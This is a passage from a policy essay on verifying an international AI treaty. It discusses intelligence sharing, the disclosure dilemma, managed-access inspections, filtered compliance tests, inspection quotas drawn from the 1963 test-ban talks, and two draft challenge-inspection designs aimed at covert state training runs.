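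The monitor can sometimes find evidence of the same fact that it can safely reveal. If an informant names a warehouse, analysts can buy a commercial image of it or look for a permit, and base their questions about the site on that evidence. This works for buildings and shipments, but rarely for a training run inside a declared data centre.

The United States and the Soviet Union created a joint commission for such questions after the SALT I agreements of 1972, and kept its proceedings private. In 1973 American intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design, which might have been meant for forbidden missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts. The Americans kept watching, and closed the matter in early 1977. Meanwhile the Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid work on American missile silos, and the United States eventually made the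 shelters smaller. Neither dispute became a crisis, but a covert AI project could achieve a great deal in the four years it took to close the first. The planned US–China incident channel could carry a question about a suspect site, but nothing published so far obliges either side to answer it.

### The disclosure dilemma

To go further, a monitor usually has to persuade other governments, and the details that would persuade them may reveal how it got the evidence. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. Staying silent may let the violation continue, but disclosing the intelligence may leave them unable to detect the next one.

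Publishing evidence puts a source at little risk when the accused already knows the method. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 two years earlier, so the pictures revealed little about how the Americans had obtained them. Publishing an intercepted call between two engineers would be much riskier, because the engineers would change their phones and their employer would look for other leaks.

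Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can receive secret evidence, act on it and keep the source hidden. To test the idea, they compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that member states shared more intelligence once the IAEA was better able to protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The first result is easier to believe than the second, because other changes could also explain a decline in secret facilities. The Cold War had just ended, and the IAEA gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s after it had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Any count also leaves out facilities that nobody has found.

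Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers sharing intelligence critical to effective verification, though he accepts that it is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors.

When the IAEA receives a tip, it compares it with the country's declarations, its own inspection results and other information, then asks the country for an explanation or for access. Scher and colleagues point out that the agency's standard agreements require it to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information, and that staff who leak it can face criminal penalties.

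In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's own samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced, and American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden waste sites near Yongbyon. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the sites and showed the images to its board of governors. The images persuaded the board to support the demand, but North Korea refused to let inspectors in and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

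Iran's case was harder because Iran could not see much of the evidence. Several governments gave the IAEA documents about suspected work on nuclear weapons, which Iran called forgeries. In August 2009 the agency reported that it was struggling to make progress because the suppliers would not let it share more of the documents with Iran. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten member states, which it judged credible overall. With so many suppliers, the assessment was less likely to rest on one service's error, although some of them might have relied on the same source. But even if Iran had been innocent, it would have had difficulty answering documents it could not read.

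Carnegie and Carson find that secrecy also gives subtle leverage to the states that supply the intelligence, and that it conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. An AI secretariat that depended on American tips would tend to look where the United States wanted it to.

Publishing an accusation can do harm beyond losing the source. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because it shows other states how common cheating is and makes the cheater look more threatening. They think governments that understand this will publicise violations selectively. For AI, the increased sense of threat could be severe. News of a covert Chinese cluster, even a small one, might convince Washington that it needs one too. However, independent researchers cannot correct an accusation that stays secret.

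### What the inspected state stands to lose

An innocent state may have good reason to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it gives the other side a military advantage. If no level of access satisfies both requirements, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

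Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that rewards it for not doing so. In each period, secret work costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of producing the weapon, which immediately becomes known. If the work fails, the monitor still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a deal can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*S* is the largest reward the monitor can offer, and *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is 10 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The right side is then 8, so the monitor has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only a fifth, the left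 side is 5.6 and the deal fails unless inspectors raise the detection rate to a third. But the inspectors may also learn where the inspected country is weak. If that knowledge makes an attack attractive enough, the monitoring state will break the deal itself.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust German promises without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe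 and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy largely because the other side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would reassure them.

The model assumes that the monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Real sensors do raise false alarms, and each one can lead to a demand to enter an innocent site. A state that keeps every promise therefore still exposes some secrets each year, and more if the monitor's sensors are poor.

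According to the War on the Rocks article, a monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology, such as small satellites and AI, can make arms control harder when the information it gathers is also useful for gaining a military advantage.

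### Managed access and filtered answers

The usual compromise is managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to hide or remove things unrelated to the allegation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present.

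Most of this would work for an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could count the servers and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records while the host kept its screens off. They would learn whether the hall held undeclared chips, but not much else. An alarm about a forbidden run is harder to settle, because the logs and code inspectors would need are also what the host most wants to protect.

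Baker and colleagues would therefore separate the test from the people who receive its result. A fixed program could examine the records and report only whether they comply. Human auditors could investigate more flexibly, but they would remember what they learned, so they might have to volunteer to work in physical isolation. AI auditors could also follow up clues and then have their memories wiped, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the parties publish some details of the checks so that everybody can vet them, and keep others confidential so that cheaters cannot prepare.

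Even a yes-or-no answer leaks information if the monitor can choose the questions. Suppose a secret run used somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. A monitor could find its size to within a factor of two in four questions, by asking each time whether it was above or below the logarithmic midpoint of the remaining range. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often a monitor can repeat them.

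War on the Rocks calls the general requirement filterability. The answer about compliance should be separable from the secrets around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The article warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with power data and satellite images. Future AI systems might also extract more from stored data than today's can, which is a good reason to delete the data once the compliance question is settled. Whether any of this would work against a determined state is still conjecture.

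### Seven inspections or three

If monitors can't avoid false alarms and each inspection exposes something, an agreement has to specify how many inspections a state must accept. This quota is in effect an allowance for false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about an inspection quota.

In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year in answer to an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962 to accept what he took to be an American proposal, but Kennedy said nobody had made that proposal. The misunderstanding came from two informal conversations that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had held with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print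 Volume VII* records that the Soviet side thought Dean had offered two to four inspections, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

The two sides met ten times in January 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* shows how each justified its number. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, said that the quota was related to the number of unidentified events, tremors that might be earthquakes or explosions. Better data from seismic stations would reduce that number, so Washington could ask for fewer visits. Nikolai Fedorenko asked for specific values. Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and admitted that political judgement played a part. Fedorenko replied that Washington had already halved its demand, which showed that the earlier figure had no foundation. His criticism of the precision was fair,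 but a government should also have halved its demand if its seismology had improved.

The visits would have been intrusive. With few seismic stations nearby, inspectors could not locate a tremor precisely, so the Americans wanted to search an area of 700 to 800 square kilometres, about the size of New York City, around each one. The Americans accepted safeguards for sensitive areas. Semyon Tsarapkin, another Soviet negotiator, said his country would not allow eight to ten visits a year.

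The talks ended on 31 January. An American briefing note quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* described this as a tactical move to get better terms, not a loss of interest in a ban. In February, Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, and the negotiators settled for the partial ban.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 sites, a sensor flagged about 50 innocent sites and had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the single covert one. If inspectors use a quota of seven inspections on flagged sites chosen at random, they have a 12 per cent chance of reaching the covert site (0.9 × 7 ÷ 51). If they visit only flagged sites that the engineer from the same example also names, an average of 1.5 false alarms remain, because the engineer names 60 per cent of covert sites but only 3 per cent of innocent ones.

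| Inspections a year | Chance of reaching the covert site with the sensor alone | Chance with the sensor and the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 51% |
| 7 | 12% | 54% |
| 20 | 35% | 54% |
| Enough for every alarm | 90% | 54% |

With these figures, better evidence is worth far more than the four inspections that separated Washington and Moscow. With a quota of three inspections, the engineer's information raises the chance of detection by 46 percentage points, while four more inspections without it raise the chance by only seven points. When inspections are plentiful, relying on him lowers the chance of detection, because he fails to name the covert site 40 per cent of the time.

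A larger inspection quota also helps to protect the source. If inspectors visit only the places he names, a security service can narrow its suspects to the people who knew about all of them. With seven inspections, the monitor can send inspectors to two sites that he named and five that he did not. With three, visiting the same two sites would leave only one inspection to disguise the pattern.

Foster also pointed out that a monitor has to keep one inspection almost until the end of the year, because a state that knew the quota was used up could cheat safely until January. For most of the year, a quota of three therefore allows only two inspections, and a quota of 20 allows 19. It would help to give back any inspection that finds a breach. The quota would then count only false alarms, and a monitor with good evidence would never run out.

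### Two designs for AI

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that wants a challenge inspection notifies the accused, the head of the treaty's technical body and its governing council of its concern. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues suggest that even five may be too many. If the council then approves an inspection, the accused has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, the site may be kept under surveillance, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

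If a monitor waited for the full explanation and the council approved the visit at once, inspectors would arrive on about the sixth day. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size in three days. The exit searches would stop lorries but would not prevent a model from being sent out over a network. A state can request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, and this would be wiser whenever the evidence is digital.

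The weakest point is that the council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China, its two initial members, could each veto a visit to their own territory. A veto would raise suspicion, but by Coe and Vaynman's argument an innocent state might cast one to protect its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Even so, no country appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection, so a strong right to inspect may go unused.

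The draft's rules on intelligence have a similar flaw. A special division would receive tips from governments and protect the secrets in them, but the technical body would have to pass everything, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Washington reported a suspect site in China, Beijing would get the report too. The arrangement could work well for tips about other countries, but both governments would probably withhold their best evidence about each other, as Carnegie and Carson's work would predict. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues mention a rule that might fix this, used by intelligence agencies, which forbids passing on shared information without the originator's permission.

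National intelligence is one of Baker and colleagues' six layers, but they give it a looser role, with each government collecting and analysing its own. They concede that this layer is more adversarial than the others and harder for third parties to check. They also compare a two-country arrangement with a neutral verifier. The accused might trust a neutral body more, but it would lack the great powers' intelligence unless they shared it. A possible compromise is a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Baker and colleagues do not set out to design institutions, so negotiators would have to add the voting rules, deadlines and quotas.

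Baker and colleagues' filtered tests would keep an innocent developer's models and code from the inspectors, but they would not protect an informant whose tip led inspectors to test the site. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a procedure for acting on a tip, but its information-sharing rule would expose the informant to the government he had reported.

Neither settles who should judge evidence that the accuser will not show the accused. A small panel from countries that both sides accept could review the evidence and say only whether it justifies a visit. The accused would still have to open a site for reasons it could not examine, and the panel's members would become obvious targets for both countries' intelligence services.
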